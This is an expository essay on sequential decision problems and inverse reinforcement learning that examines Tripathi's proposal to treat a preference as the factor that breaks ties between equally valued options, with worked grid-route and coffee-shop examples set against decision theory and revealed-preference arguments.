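# Preference as a tie-breaker between equally valued options in sequential decision problems

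## What is a sequential decision problem, and when are two options in it equally valued?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn, by acting, to collect as much reward as possible. The agent may be a robot, a program or a mathematical model of a person. Some of this research concerns robots that should do a task the way a particular person would like, so it needs a definition of what the person prefers. A preference is usually defined as favouring one option over another. Tripathi (2023), in *Breaking the Tie*, instead treated a preference as the factor that breaks a tie between options the person regards as equivalent. Assessing this idea requires knowing what makes two options equivalent, which in a task with many steps depends on everything that can happen after each choice.

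In a sequential decision problem, an agent makes several choices in a row, and earlier choices affect what it can do or gain later. According to ArtInt's *Sequential Decisions*, part of an online artificial intelligence textbook, one should consider for each decision which actions are available and what information the agent has, or will have, when it acts.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical form of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of notes for an MIT machine learning course, gives the example of an old, unreliable machine that washes and paints objects.

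The state is the situation at a given moment, here whether the object is dirty, clean, painted or ejected. The action is the button the operator presses next (wash, paint or eject). The transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state. For example, if the operator paints a clean object, it comes out painted with probability 0.8, stays clean with probability 0.1 and gets covered in rusty dust with probability 0.1. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the object got there, which is what "Markov" means. The reward function R gives each action in each state a task reward, a number that measures how good that step is by the standard of the task. Ejecting a painted object earns 10, ejecting any other object earns 0, and every wash or paint before that earns −3.

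The last component is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. Discounting matters most in problems with no end. Without it, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 2 at every step both add up to infinity, so comparing the sums cannot rank the second above the first. With γ below 1, both sums are finite and the second is twice as large.

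A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of action, with later rewards discounted in some problems. Because chance affects the outcome, we compare policies by their expected return, which is the average return over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

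To compare single actions one needs the action value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return of taking action a in state s now and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

The term R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the rest of the equation gives the value of future rewards. For each possible next state s′, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action a′ available there. Taking the maximum assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards. The sum Σ adds these values over all possible next states, weighting each by the probability T(s, a, s′) of reaching that state. The factor γ discounts the total because it arrives one step later.

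Q appears on both sides of the equations, but in a problem with a last step one can calculate it backwards from the end. Suppose the operator has a clean object and two button presses left, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). On the last press, ejecting a painted object is worth 10 and ejecting an unpainted one is worth 0. Painting now is therefore worth −3 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 5, while ejecting now is worth 0, so painting is the better action even though its immediate reward is lower. Problems without a last step can't be solved backwards in this way, but the equations still have exactly one solution as long as γ is below 1.

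### Exact ties

Two actions are exactly tied in a state when they have the same action value, Q, there. Equal immediate rewards are neither necessary nor sufficient for a tie, because Q also depends on future rewards.

A tie leaves something to decide only when it is for the highest value. With one press left and a dirty object in the machine, washing and painting are both worth −3, but ejecting is worth 0, so an operator who wants the best return would choose neither of the tied actions. The MIT notes define the "action gap" as the difference in value between the best action and the next best, so a tie for best has a gap of zero. The notes add that the optimal values are unique but the optimal policy need not be, and that when several actions are best, one can typically break the tie at random. The task itself gives no reason to prefer one of these actions over another.

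An exact tie can also disappear when returns are calculated differently. Suppose one plan gives a reward of −1 now and −2 at the next step, while another gives −2 now and then −1. Without discounting, both return −3, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first returns −2.8 and the second −2.9. Options that tie in expected return can also differ in risk. A certain reward of −4 has the same expected return as an even chance of −3 or −5, but many people would prefer one to the other.

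### Six equal routes across a grid

A three-by-three grid shows how ties are distributed over a task. A walker starts in the top left corner, has to reach the bottom right corner, and may move only right or down. Each move gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. Every route consists of two moves right and two moves down, which can be ordered in six ways, so there are six routes, each with a return of −4.

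The Bellman equation, worked backwards from the goal, gives the best return the walker can still get from each cell:

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | −4 (start) | −3 | −2 |
| Middle row | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Bottom row | −2 | −1 | 0 (goal) |

At the start, moving right gives a reward of −1 and leads to a cell with value −3, so its action value is −1 + (−3) = −4. Moving down has the same value. The two moves also tie exactly in the top middle, left middle and centre cells. In the other four cells where the walker has to move, which are on the right and bottom edges, only one move is available.

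The edges of the grid, not the reward, force those last moves. The reward settles a choice only when the options differ in value. Suppose that entering the top right corner gives a reward of −2 instead of −1. The route that goes right twice and then down twice now returns −5, while the other five still return −4. In the top middle cell, moving right is now worth −4 and moving down −3, so the reward determines that choice. The first move remains open because right and down still tie at −4. Tasks with rewards typically have some choices with a single best option and others with several.

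The altered grid also shows why a tie between two actions differs from a tie between whole courses of action. Moving right and moving down tie at the start because an action value assumes the best continuation, yet one of the three routes that begin with a move right is worse than all the others. Routes can also tie when their first moves do not. If entering the left middle cell also costs 2, every route that begins with a move down returns −5, the same as the route through the top right corner, but moving right at the start is worth −4 and moving down −5. The two kinds of tie agree only for the best routes. If two routes both achieve the highest possible return, then in the cell where they separate, both moves must be among the best.

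Even in the original grid, where everything ties, choosing a move at a time is not the same as choosing a route. If the walker tosses a fair coin at every open cell, each of the two routes that follow the outer edge needs only two tosses and comes up with probability 1/4. Each of the other four needs three tosses and comes up with probability 1/8. A walker who rolled a die to select a whole route would take each with probability 1/6. (And a walker who dislikes turning corners cares about the route as a whole, not about any one move.)

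### Equal by what measure?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective, comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing against another. Strict preference, written A ≻ B, means A is better than B. Indifference, A ∼ B, means they are equal in value. Weak preference, A ≽ B, means A is at least as good as B, and logicians usually define the other two relations from it. The preference is strict if weak preference holds in only one direction, and the person is indifferent if it holds in both.

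Someone who strictly prefers one option to another cannot, on the same ranking, also strictly prefer the second to the first or be indifferent between them. A preference can therefore break a tie only if there are two rankings, one on which the options are equal and another on which they are not.

Indifference is also different from having no ranking. Someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, yet not judge the two losses equal. Sometimes more thought or information would settle the ranking, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that sometimes nothing would. Action values are numbers, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a Markov decision process includes a complete ranking whether or not the person it models has one.

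The same words describe what a person wants and what is better in some impersonal sense, and the logic is much the same in both uses, so the two are easy to confuse. The six routes across the grid have equal task reward, but they might well differ in shade, noise, or how much a given walker enjoys them. "Equally valued" is therefore incomplete until someone states the measure. An exact tie always means equal expected return under the task reward R. If the returns differ but the person treats the options as equivalent, the tie is only perceived. Tripathi counts both cases as ties.

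### Inferring a reward from behaviour

The person's own measure is usually hidden, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover it from what the person does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. That function is the human's reward, written R̂ to distinguish it from the task reward R. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three early algorithms for this problem. The inference needs an assumption about how people's rewards lead to their actions, as *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) stresses. The standard assumptions are, in effect, that the person acts optimally apart from some noise.

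Even if that assumption is true, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016) separated the causes in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the person did. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, only changes the units. More seriously, the behaviour may contain too little evidence to distinguish two reward functions that really are different. In their example, an agent always takes a shortest path to a cell x. The observed paths fit a reward at x alone, but they also fit a smaller additional reward at another cell, y, which the agent passes through whenever a shortest path to x allows it.

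The nine-cell grid has the same problem. Suppose an observer sees the walker go right twice and then down twice. The task reward R fits because this route is one of six tied for best. A reward of zero everywhere also fits. R with a bonus of 0.1 for entering the top right corner fits too, since the bonus raises the route's return to −3.9 and makes it the only best one. A bonus of 0.5 would fit just as well.

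Some recent methods no longer require a single answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole set of reward functions consistent with the demonstrations and allows for demonstrators who fall short of the optimum by a stated amount. The constant reward remains in the set, and without further requirements an algorithm may return it, depending on its tie-breaking rule.

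For many purposes the ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that a learner who only wants an optimal policy can use any reward function that has the same optimal policies as the true one. But a bonus that breaks a tie changes which policies are optimal. In the original grid, a policy names a move for each of the four open cells, and all 16 possible policies are optimal under R. With the bonus on the top right corner, only the four that go right both at the start and in the top middle cell remain optimal. A learner who recovered R alone would know how to cross the grid optimally under R but not which route this walker prefers.

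## What does it mean to say that a preference breaks the tie?

Two documents set out the tie-breaker account. Tripathi, Cao and Hayes state it in a few paragraphs in an undated research poster, *Preference is a Tie-Breaker, A New Definition for Reinforcement Learning*. Tripathi's master's thesis, written at the University of Colorado under Bradley Hayes, builds a method on it. The thesis credits the definition to a manuscript by Xinyu Cao and Hayes, "Preference in IRL – what does it mean?" (IRL is inverse reinforcement learning), but gives no venue or year. The manuscript does not seem to be public. Searches by title, author and laboratory find no copy, and Tripathi's list of research does not include it. Any further argument Cao and Hayes made for the definition is therefore unknown.

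One paper on robots that share a task with a person criticised decades of work on learning preferences for producing no rigorous specification of "preference" that separates it from the specification of the task. Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had likewise found no common definition in their field, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no unified treatment yet serves all the disciplines that use the notion. Precise definitions exist, such as the relations of strict preference and indifference, but they don't separate what a person happens to favour from what the task demands. A robot that watches someone carry a full cup around the left side of a table should learn that keeping the cup upright is part of the job, while going left may only be this person's habit.

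### The strict claim

In the strict version of the claim, a preference can exist only where several options have the same expected reward. Where one option is best, choosing it simply maximizes reward, and choosing any other is a mistake. Tripathi and colleagues add that in many tasks the reward fully determines the optimal behaviour, leaving no room for preference.

"Expected reward" has to mean expected return here, and the options must tie for best. Suppose an operator has a dirty object and one press left, and chooses to paint because painting is more fun than washing. That is still a mistake, because ejecting is worth more than either.

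In the grid where entering the top right corner gives −2 instead of −1, moving down from the top middle cell is better than moving right. A walker who moves right because they love the view from the corner is therefore making a mistake. In the original grid, where entering the corner gives −1, the same move for the same reason is a preference. The walker's taste is the same in both grids, and only the reward for entering the corner differs. On the strict claim, whether a person has a preference therefore depends partly on the task, so nobody could establish it by studying the person alone.

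The claim also assumes that the task reward R includes everything that matters. Without that assumption, the poster could not call the move towards the corner "incorrect". A walker who enjoys the view could object that R does not include that enjoyment.

### Near ties and the three verdicts

Taken strictly, the claim would make it a mistake to accept $1,000,000 when $1,000,001 was on offer. Tripathi and colleagues use this example to introduce a looser claim, that a person may regard two options as functionally equivalent because their expected rewards are close enough, even though the reward function assigns them different values. A preference can then break this perceived tie as it would an exact one.

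A second reward function, R_Human, represents the person's interpretation of the reward. An observer derives it from the person's behaviour, assuming that "preference must break ties". If the person makes a choice that is suboptimal under R, the observer constructs R_Human so that this choice is equivalent to an optimal one.

The assumption needs a limit, because otherwise an observer could excuse any behaviour by supposing that the person saw a tie. The poster therefore classifies R_Human in one of three ways. It is *identical* if the person agrees with the true reward function. It is *admissible* if the person disagrees but the resulting policy still meets the baseline requirements for success. It is *inadmissible* if the policy fails those requirements, in which case the robot should not adapt to it.

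Suppose the baseline in the altered grid requires a return of at least −6. The walker who goes through the corner for the view returns −5, so the verdict is admissible. If entering the corner gave −10 and the walker still went there, the return would be −13 and the verdict inadmissible. The paper compares reward functions to decide whether the person agrees with the task, but it uses the policy to decide whether a disagreement is tolerable. This seems sensible, because a person can have a very strange reward function and still behave acceptably, and a robot that has to work with this person mainly needs information about the behaviour.

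### The two coffee shops

Tripathi illustrates this with a commuter who wants a coffee on the way to work. Shops A and B are on equally long routes and sell the same products at the same prices, so Tripathi treats them as equivalent. Shop A plays loud music in the morning, and the commuter's preference for a calm morning breaks the tie in favor of B.

Now B becomes a slightly longer detour. If the commuter still goes there, Tripathi says that the commuter perceives the options as equivalent and prefers B. Finally B becomes a very long detour, and Tripathi asks whether choosing it would still be reasonable. Somewhere between the short detour and the long one there should be a threshold, δ, beyond which the preference no longer counts as a tie-breaker and is incompatible with the task. (Tripathi also uses δ for the extra cost of the detour, but here it means only the threshold, which the thesis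 derives from the spread of returns that chance produces under the optimal policy.)

When the routes are equal, Tripathi describes the shops as having no quantitative difference, although one is louder and loudness is as easy to measure as distance. The shops tie only because the task reward includes distance, price and selection but not noise. The commuter does not regard them as equal in every respect, or there would be no reason to go to B.

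The short detour is harder to interpret. One commuter might not care about an extra minute. Another might dislike the extra minute but decide that quiet is worth it, which looks like an ordinary trade-off between two things of value. Both go to B, and since Tripathi infers the perceived tie from the choice, both fall in the same class.

The long detour changes the question from whether the commuter regards the shops as equivalent to whether the choice is reasonable given the task. These questions can have different answers. Someone with a free morning might not care about forty extra minutes, but a robot with a delivery to make could still be right not to copy the route.

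### What the person is supposed to know

Tripathi assumes that a person demonstrates the behaviour they prefer and has complete knowledge of the environment. Any difference between the person's reward and the task reward is then due to preference alone. Tripathi contrasts this with earlier work, co-written by Hayes, which assumed that the human and the robot could have different mental models of the task and used "reward coaching" to reduce the resulting risk.

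The assumptions simplify the inference, but they can make it wrong. We would infer that a commuter prefers B even if they went there because of an out-of-date map or a coin toss.

Complete knowledge also limits what a perceived tie can be. A commuter who knows everything about the two routes knows that B is a minute longer, so "perceiving" them as equivalent has to mean knowing about the extra minute and not caring. Tripathi is not consistent about this, because the thesis also describes preference as causing the human and the agent to *understand* the environment differently, which suggests a mistaken belief. The $1,000,000 example fits the first interpretation better, since anyone can see which number is larger.

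### How this differs from the usual definition

Most research on learning preferences defines a preference as a comparison between options. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) uses the logicians' relations of strict preference and indifference, typically between trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Under this definition, two options cannot be tied if one is preferred to the other.

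Current systems still work this way. In *PrefO2O* (2026), an annotator compares two segments of behaviour and gives one label if the first is better, another if the second is better, and a third for indifference. The system then fits a reward model to the labels. It adds up the modelled rewards along each segment and turns the two sums, R_A and R_B, into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model:

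P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the sums are equal, the probability is one half. The larger the difference, the closer the probability gets to 0 or 1. In this model, a preference is a difference in reward with some noise added.

*Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) goes further in the same direction. When a teacher labels two behaviours as equal, the method trains the reward model to give them similar values. Suppose a teacher thinks only about getting coffee and labels the routes to A and B as equal. The method would push their learned rewards together and remove any sign of a taste for quiet mornings from that comparison, whereas Tripathi and colleagues look for preference in such ties.

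Some options look tied only because the comparison leaves out later rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example with two segments that each last two steps, at a reward of −1 per step. Both add up to −2, so a model that uses only these sums rates them equally. The paper proposes a model based on regret, meaning how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour, and this model ranks one segment above the other. The paper predicts that most readers will also favour that segment. This counts as a preference under a comparative definition, but not under the strict tie-breaker claim, because the favoured segment is better once later rewards are included and the task reward therefore prescribes it.

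The definitions also differ in what kind of thing a preference is. In the comparative definition, it is a relation between options. Tripathi describes it as an underlying factor, something in the person that explains the choice. Other roboticists also place it in the person. *We'll give you what you want* (Abdel-Keream, Bessler and colleagues, 2023) defines a preference as a disposition to tend towards some of the available options when making decisions. This definition doesn't require the options to be equal in any respect, so one could accept it and reject the claim about ties.

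The important difference between the two definitions is that the tie-breaker account starts from a task reward that is already known, and measures the person's choices against it. Tripathi's thesis also learns from demonstrations instead of explicit comparisons, because it is hard to generate informative questions, numerical ratings can be unintuitive, and people need some skill at the task to give useful answers. The use of demonstrations doesn't really separate the definitions, though, because, as Wirth and colleagues point out, one can turn demonstrations into comparisons by treating a demonstrated trajectory as preferred to all the others.

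A comparative definition has no such baseline, so a commuter who chose coffee shop B prefers B however long the detour is. The tie-breaker account was supposed to use its baseline to set a lower limit on cumulative reward, below which a robot should not adopt the preference, and to describe how a person perceives a task. Tripathi saw the lower limit as a matter of safety, since a robot that copies every human preference may copy dangerous ones.

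### Does a preference require R and R̂ to differ?

Tripathi states that preference can exist only if R ≠ R̂, where R̂ is the reward function learned from the person's demonstrations. The argument is that if the person valued one path over another, R̂ would reflect this.

Whether the argument works depends on how one obtains R̂. Suppose R̂ may be any reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Then R itself qualifies for a walker who always crosses the original grid through the top right corner, even though this walker has the kind of preference that the strict claim describes.

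The thesis uses a narrower method, which rescues the argument in this case. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person takes routes of equal reward with equal probability and that better routes become exponentially more likely. Under R, each route across the grid then has probability 1/6. A walker who takes the corner route 90% of the time does not fit. Adding a bonus b for entering that corner changes the probability of the route to

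exp(b) / (exp(b) + 5)

which reaches 0.9 when b is about 3.8. So R̂ has to differ from R. (The bonus records how regularly the walker takes the route. It need not be the price the walker would pay to keep taking it.)

Even this depends on how the observer describes the task. The method learns a weight for each feature of a state, and it adds no preference beyond what is needed to match the features. If the only feature is the number of moves, all six routes look the same, and no choice of weight can make the corner route more likely than the others. R̂ would then agree with R about every route, even though the walker went through the corner every day. The commuter's preference for quiet will not appear in the learned reward unless noise is one of the features.

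A difference between R and R̂ also does not prove that there is a preference. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of behaviour the same. One such change, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the undiscounted grid, let Φ be 0.5 at the top right corner and 0 elsewhere. The walker gains 0.5 on entering the corner and loses 0.5 on leaving it, so the corner route still returns −4 and every tie between routes remains under the new reward function.

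For some models of behaviour, theorists know exactly which changes to the reward function leave the policy the same. One is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses better actions more often and equally good actions equally often. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that two reward functions give such an agent the same policy only if they differ by potential shaping and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward. Doubling every reward does change the policy, because the agent then chooses the better action more reliably, but it doesn't break any ties. So a careful walker and a careless one could have different reward functions in this model even though neither favours any of the six routes.

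A wrong model of a person can make them appear to have a preference they don't have. A walker who tosses a coin at every open cell of the original grid has no preference, but follows each outer edge twice as often as any other route. The method of Ziebart and colleagues assigns each route a probability of 1/6, so to match the walker's behaviour exactly it would have to add a bonus of about 0.69 for each of the two outer corners. Preference is then possible by Tripathi's condition, and because the thesis attributes every difference in reward to preference, its account implies that the walker prefers the outer corners.

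The condition R ≠ R̂ is therefore too strong on one interpretation of R̂ and never sufficient by itself. A better condition would compare rankings instead of numbers, and require R̂ to rank one of the options tied under R above the others.

### Where is the tie?

The poster and the thesis also disagree about what the person's reward function contains. In the poster, Tripathi and colleagues require that a choice that is suboptimal under R be equivalent to an optimal one under R_Human. This most naturally means that R_Human contains the tie and a preference outside R_Human breaks it. In the thesis, Tripathi uses R̂ to model the preference itself, so R̂ should rank the chosen option above the others.

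The short detour shows the conflict. Suppose the trip through A takes 20 minutes, the trip through B takes 21, and each minute carries a penalty of 1. The last two columns use invented values that fit the two descriptions.

| | Task reward R | Person's reward if it contains the tie | Person's reward if it contains the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A, loud | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Shop B, quiet | −21 | −20 | −19 |
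| Ranking | A above B | A and B tied | B above A |

The two documents contradict each other when the routes are exactly equal. If a commuter agrees that the routes tie and then picks the quiet one, the commuter's R_Human is identical to R. This is where preferences exist under the strict claim, but under Tripathi's condition there is no preference when the two rewards are identical.

The documents fit together best if the person's choice has two steps. The person first sorts the options by task reward and treats those close enough to the best as tied. A second criterion, such as quiet, then decides among the tied options. If only exact ties count, this is a lexicographic order, a ranking in which the second criterion matters only when options tie on the first. Dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The looser claim adds slack, a permitted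 shortfall on the first criterion within which the second one decides.

On this interpretation, R_Human describes the result of the first step, and R̂ is an observer's estimate of both steps together. The commuter can accept the values the task reward assigns to the routes and still have a preference, because the preference enters at the second step. The strict claim allows no slack, and the $1,000,000 example requires at least one dollar of it.

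However, the slack belongs to the person, while δ limits how much loss is acceptable in the task. Both documents tend to treat them as one quantity. A commuter who minds every minute has no slack, but may still take a one-minute detour because quiet matters more. That choice could fall well within δ, and Tripathi would count it as breaking a tie that the commuter never perceived. If a loss smaller than δ is enough to make a tie, then "tie" just means "small loss", and the person's perception plays no part in the definition. For perception to matter, someone has to measure the slack separately from the choice it explains, and neither document describes how to do that.

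## How does a preference differ from a difference in reward or cost?

In standard decision theory, someone who prefers the quieter of two coffee shops does not value them equally, so there is no tie for the preference to break. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that a preference, as economists use the term, ranks alternatives by everything the person considers relevant to the choice. Economists explain choices by preferences, beliefs and constraints, so if a person's preferences left out something that influences her, such as a moral commitment, they would not determine what she does.

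The ranking also has to compare complete situations. Whether Jack prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on whether he has just eaten a large dinner, is on a diet or is likely to drip ice cream on his suit. Similarly, when two shops are equally far away and charge the same prices, the commuter is still choosing between a quiet morning and a loud one, and ranks the quiet one higher.

A utility function represents such a ranking by giving larger numbers to higher-ranked options. If the commuter prefers B, every utility function that represents their ranking gives B the larger number. Hausman stresses that utility is not a special good that people seek or accumulate. The commuter therefore doesn't add up the utility of each shop, find the sums equal and then use a preference to break the tie.

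In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) rejects Hausman's definition and argues that economics does not need an explicit definition of preference. This criticism does not affect the objection to the tie-breaker account, which relies only on the ranking and the numbers that represent it.

### A tie on one measure

Defenders of the account can reply that the shops tie only on the task's measure, not overall. In Hausman's terms, the task reward R is only a partial evaluation because it leaves out noise, which the commuter's total ranking includes.

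A preference can break a tie only if the tie is partial. If the commuter ranked the shops equally on everything, including noise, no preference would be left to break the tie, although the commuter would still have to go somewhere. The economist Murray Rothbard argued that no one can choose between options they rank equally, because "every choice signifies a definite preference". *Choice and Indifference* (2010) answers with the case of a mother who sees her two sons drowning and has time to rescue only one. She loves them equally, but she prefers either rescue to none, so she rescues one. Her choice shows only that she considers this rescue no worse than the other. Similarly, one trip to B does not show that the commuter prefers B.

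The reply seems correct as far as it goes, but accepting it means making a large concession, that a tie-breaking preference is itself a difference in value on the person's own ranking. Tripathi's method treats it this way, since the human's reward R̂ is supposed to contain the preference. What counts as a preference also depends on R, as with the walker who loves the view. If the designer adds a penalty for loud music, the shops no longer tie, and going to B becomes the optimal action instead of a preference.

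The account is left with only a claim about how quiet and the length of the walk combine. Quiet might compensate for a longer walk, or it might matter only when the walks are equal or nearly equal in length.

### Three commuters and a longer walk

Suppose the trip through A takes 20 minutes, the trip through B takes 20 + d minutes, and each minute carries a penalty of 1. Three commuters all go through B when d = 0.

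The additive commuter treats quiet as worth 3 minutes. Their reward is −20 for A and −(20 + d) + 3 for B, so they go to B if d is less than 3. The lexicographic commuter compares the times first and considers noise only if the times are equal. The threshold commuter ignores time differences of up to 3 minutes, called the slack, and chooses the quieter shop. If the difference is larger, they take the shorter trip.

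The added-cost test makes the chosen option slightly worse, step by step, to see when the person switches. Here it lengthens the trip to B:

| Extra minutes to B | Additive | Lexicographic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | B | B |
| 1 | B | A | B |
| 2 | B | A | B |
| 3 | either | A | B |
| 4 | A | A | A |

When the favoured shop takes no extra minutes, all three commuters make the same choice. A choice in an exact tie shows which shop a commuter favours, but not how much they would give up for it. The strict claim, which allows preferences only in exact ties, therefore covers only the cases where these commuters can't be told apart. A taste that breaks an exact tie may be an ordinary additive taste that the commuter happens to satisfy without giving anything up.

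The lexicographic commuter switches at any extra cost, even one second. The threshold and additive commuters both switch at 3 minutes. They differ only at exactly 3 minutes, where the additive commuter is indifferent, and a slack slightly below 3 minutes would make this difference impossible to observe in practice. Of these two, only the threshold commuter perceives a tie, because the additive commuter minds every extra minute.

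Changing how loud shop A is would distinguish the two commuters. If A turns the music down until it bothers the additive commuter half as much, quiet is worth only 1.5 minutes of extra walking to them, so they switch at that point. If the music becomes twice as unpleasant as it was originally, they switch at 6 minutes. The threshold commuter switches at 3 minutes in both cases, provided they can still hear that B is quieter.

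This test assumes that the additive commuter's dislike grows with the volume. If any music spoils their morning, they might give up at most 3 minutes for quiet however loud the music is, and would then look like a threshold commuter. A choice between two equally quiet shops, 20 and 22 minutes away, could help tell them apart. An additive commuter always takes the shorter trip, while a threshold commuter might take either, unless they choose by time when the noise is equal.

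Tripathi and colleagues describe a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,000,001, which resembles the choice between two quiet shops. Only someone with a threshold could regard the sums as equivalent. But if nothing else distinguishes them, no second criterion can break the perceived tie, so the example supports the idea of slack more than the idea of a tie-breaking preference.

### Savage's small bonus

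In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) proposed a similar test for indifference. If a person regards two acts as equivalent, adding even a tiny bonus to either one should make the person choose it. If the person strictly prefers one act, a small enough bonus on the other should not change the choice. Making the trip to B slightly longer affects the comparison in the same way as making the trip to A slightly shorter, so the added-cost test is close to Savage's test carried out in steps.

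Its results for the three commuters are awkward for the tie-breaker account. The lexicographic commuter uses quiet purely as a tie-breaker, but goes to A as soon as that trip is a second shorter, and so counts as indifferent between the shops when the trips are equal. The additive commuter still goes to B, and so counts as strictly preferring it. So does the threshold commuter, who regards a small difference in time as no difference.

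Both results follow from what the test measures. Savage assumed that an indifferent person would respond to any bonus, however small, which rules out slack. The test also measures how much a person would give up for the option they prefer, and the lexicographic commuter would give up nothing. They may go to the quiet shop every morning when the trips are equal, but would not walk one second further for it.

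Savage acknowledged that the test was not a fully satisfactory definition, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. If the extra walk increases by whole minutes, a commuter who would give up 30 seconds for quiet looks lexicographic. Smaller steps can lower the estimate of how much time the commuter would give up, but no finite series of steps can show that it is zero. Savage still objected to asking people whether they felt a preference, because he wanted to settle the question from their decisions, at least in principle.

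Danan (2006) turned Savage's suggestion into a theorem in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, which distinguishes what a person would choose from what the person likes. A person who likes two options equally may still always choose the same one, which Danan calls indifferent selection.

Danan describes a person choosing between bundles of two goods. They take the bundle with the larger total quantity and, if the totals are equal, the one with more of good 1. There are at least three explanations. The person's likes might match their choices exactly, so that they like having more of good 1 when the totals are equal. They might like all bundles equally and choose by arbitrary habit. Or they might care only about the total and use good 1 only to break ties.

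The choices alone fit all three explanations. Danan assumes that people always choose an option they strictly like more, that their likes are continuous, and that any option can be improved by some arbitrarily small change. Continuity means roughly that an arbitrarily small change to the options cannot remove or reverse a strict liking. Under these assumptions, only the third explanation remains. By the same argument, the lexicographic commuter cares only about time and is indifferent when choosing the quiet shop.

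However, this conclusion depends heavily on assuming continuity, which rules out a commuter who enjoys quiet but would never give up any time for it. Someone who doubts that such people exist will find the assumption harmless, but it can't be evidence that they don't exist.

The distinction matters when someone chooses on behalf of several people. Danan describes a planner choosing between two alternatives for two people. The first person strictly prefers one alternative, and the second is indifferent but happens to choose the other. A planner who treats both choices as strict preferences sees a conflict of interests, and may fail to make a change that would benefit the first person without harming the second.

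### Writing a tie-breaker as reward

A standard reward function gives a single number for each step, so if it includes both quiet and time, it must measure them on the same scale. This suits the additive commuter, whose R̂ is the task reward plus 3 for quiet. It is less clear whether such a function can describe the lexicographic commuter, who refuses to trade between quiet and time.

In a single problem with finitely many options, it can. Suppose all trips take whole minutes, and let quiet be 1 for a quiet shop and 0 for a loud one. The reward

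−minutes + 0.5 × quiet

reproduces the lexicographic choice. A difference of a whole minute always outweighs the 0.5, so the shorter trip wins. If the times are equal, the 0.5 decides in favour of the quiet shop.

Let g be the smallest nonzero difference between any two options on the first criterion, and let h be the largest difference on the second. Multiplying the second criterion by any positive weight w below g/h and adding it to the first ensures that it only breaks ties. If two options differ on the first criterion, they differ by at least g, and the second criterion can contribute at most w × h, which is less than g. If they tie on the first criterion, only the second contributes to the difference between them.

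The bonus of 0.1 that broke the tie between the walker's six routes works in the same way. In the altered grid, it raises the return of the route through the top right corner from −5 to −4.9, which is still below the other routes' return of −4. A bonus of 1.5 would raise that route's return to −3.5, so the walker would choose it despite its lower task reward.

No single weight works in every problem. If B is 20 seconds further than A, a commuter with a weight of 0.5 still goes to B, because the preference counts for 30 seconds. The lexicographic commuter would go to A. A smaller weight would fix this case but fail for a still smaller difference, and a weight of zero would break no ties. Chance can produce small differences in expected time even if every trip takes a whole number of minutes. For example, a 10% risk of a one-minute delay on the way to B adds six seconds to the expected trip.

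The weight therefore means something different for the two commuters. The additive commuter values quiet at 3 minutes, whichever routes are available. For the lexicographic commuter, 0.5 is one of many weights small enough to reproduce the choices among these routes. An observer who used 0.5 in a different town could predict the wrong choices.

### Reproducing the best choice or the whole ranking

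Even within one problem, a weight may reproduce the best choice but not the rest of the ranking. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example with three actions, each of which has a reward on two criteria:

| Action | First criterion | Second criterion | Total with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
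| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The weighted totals put action 3 first, action 1 second and action 2 last, which is the lexicographic order.

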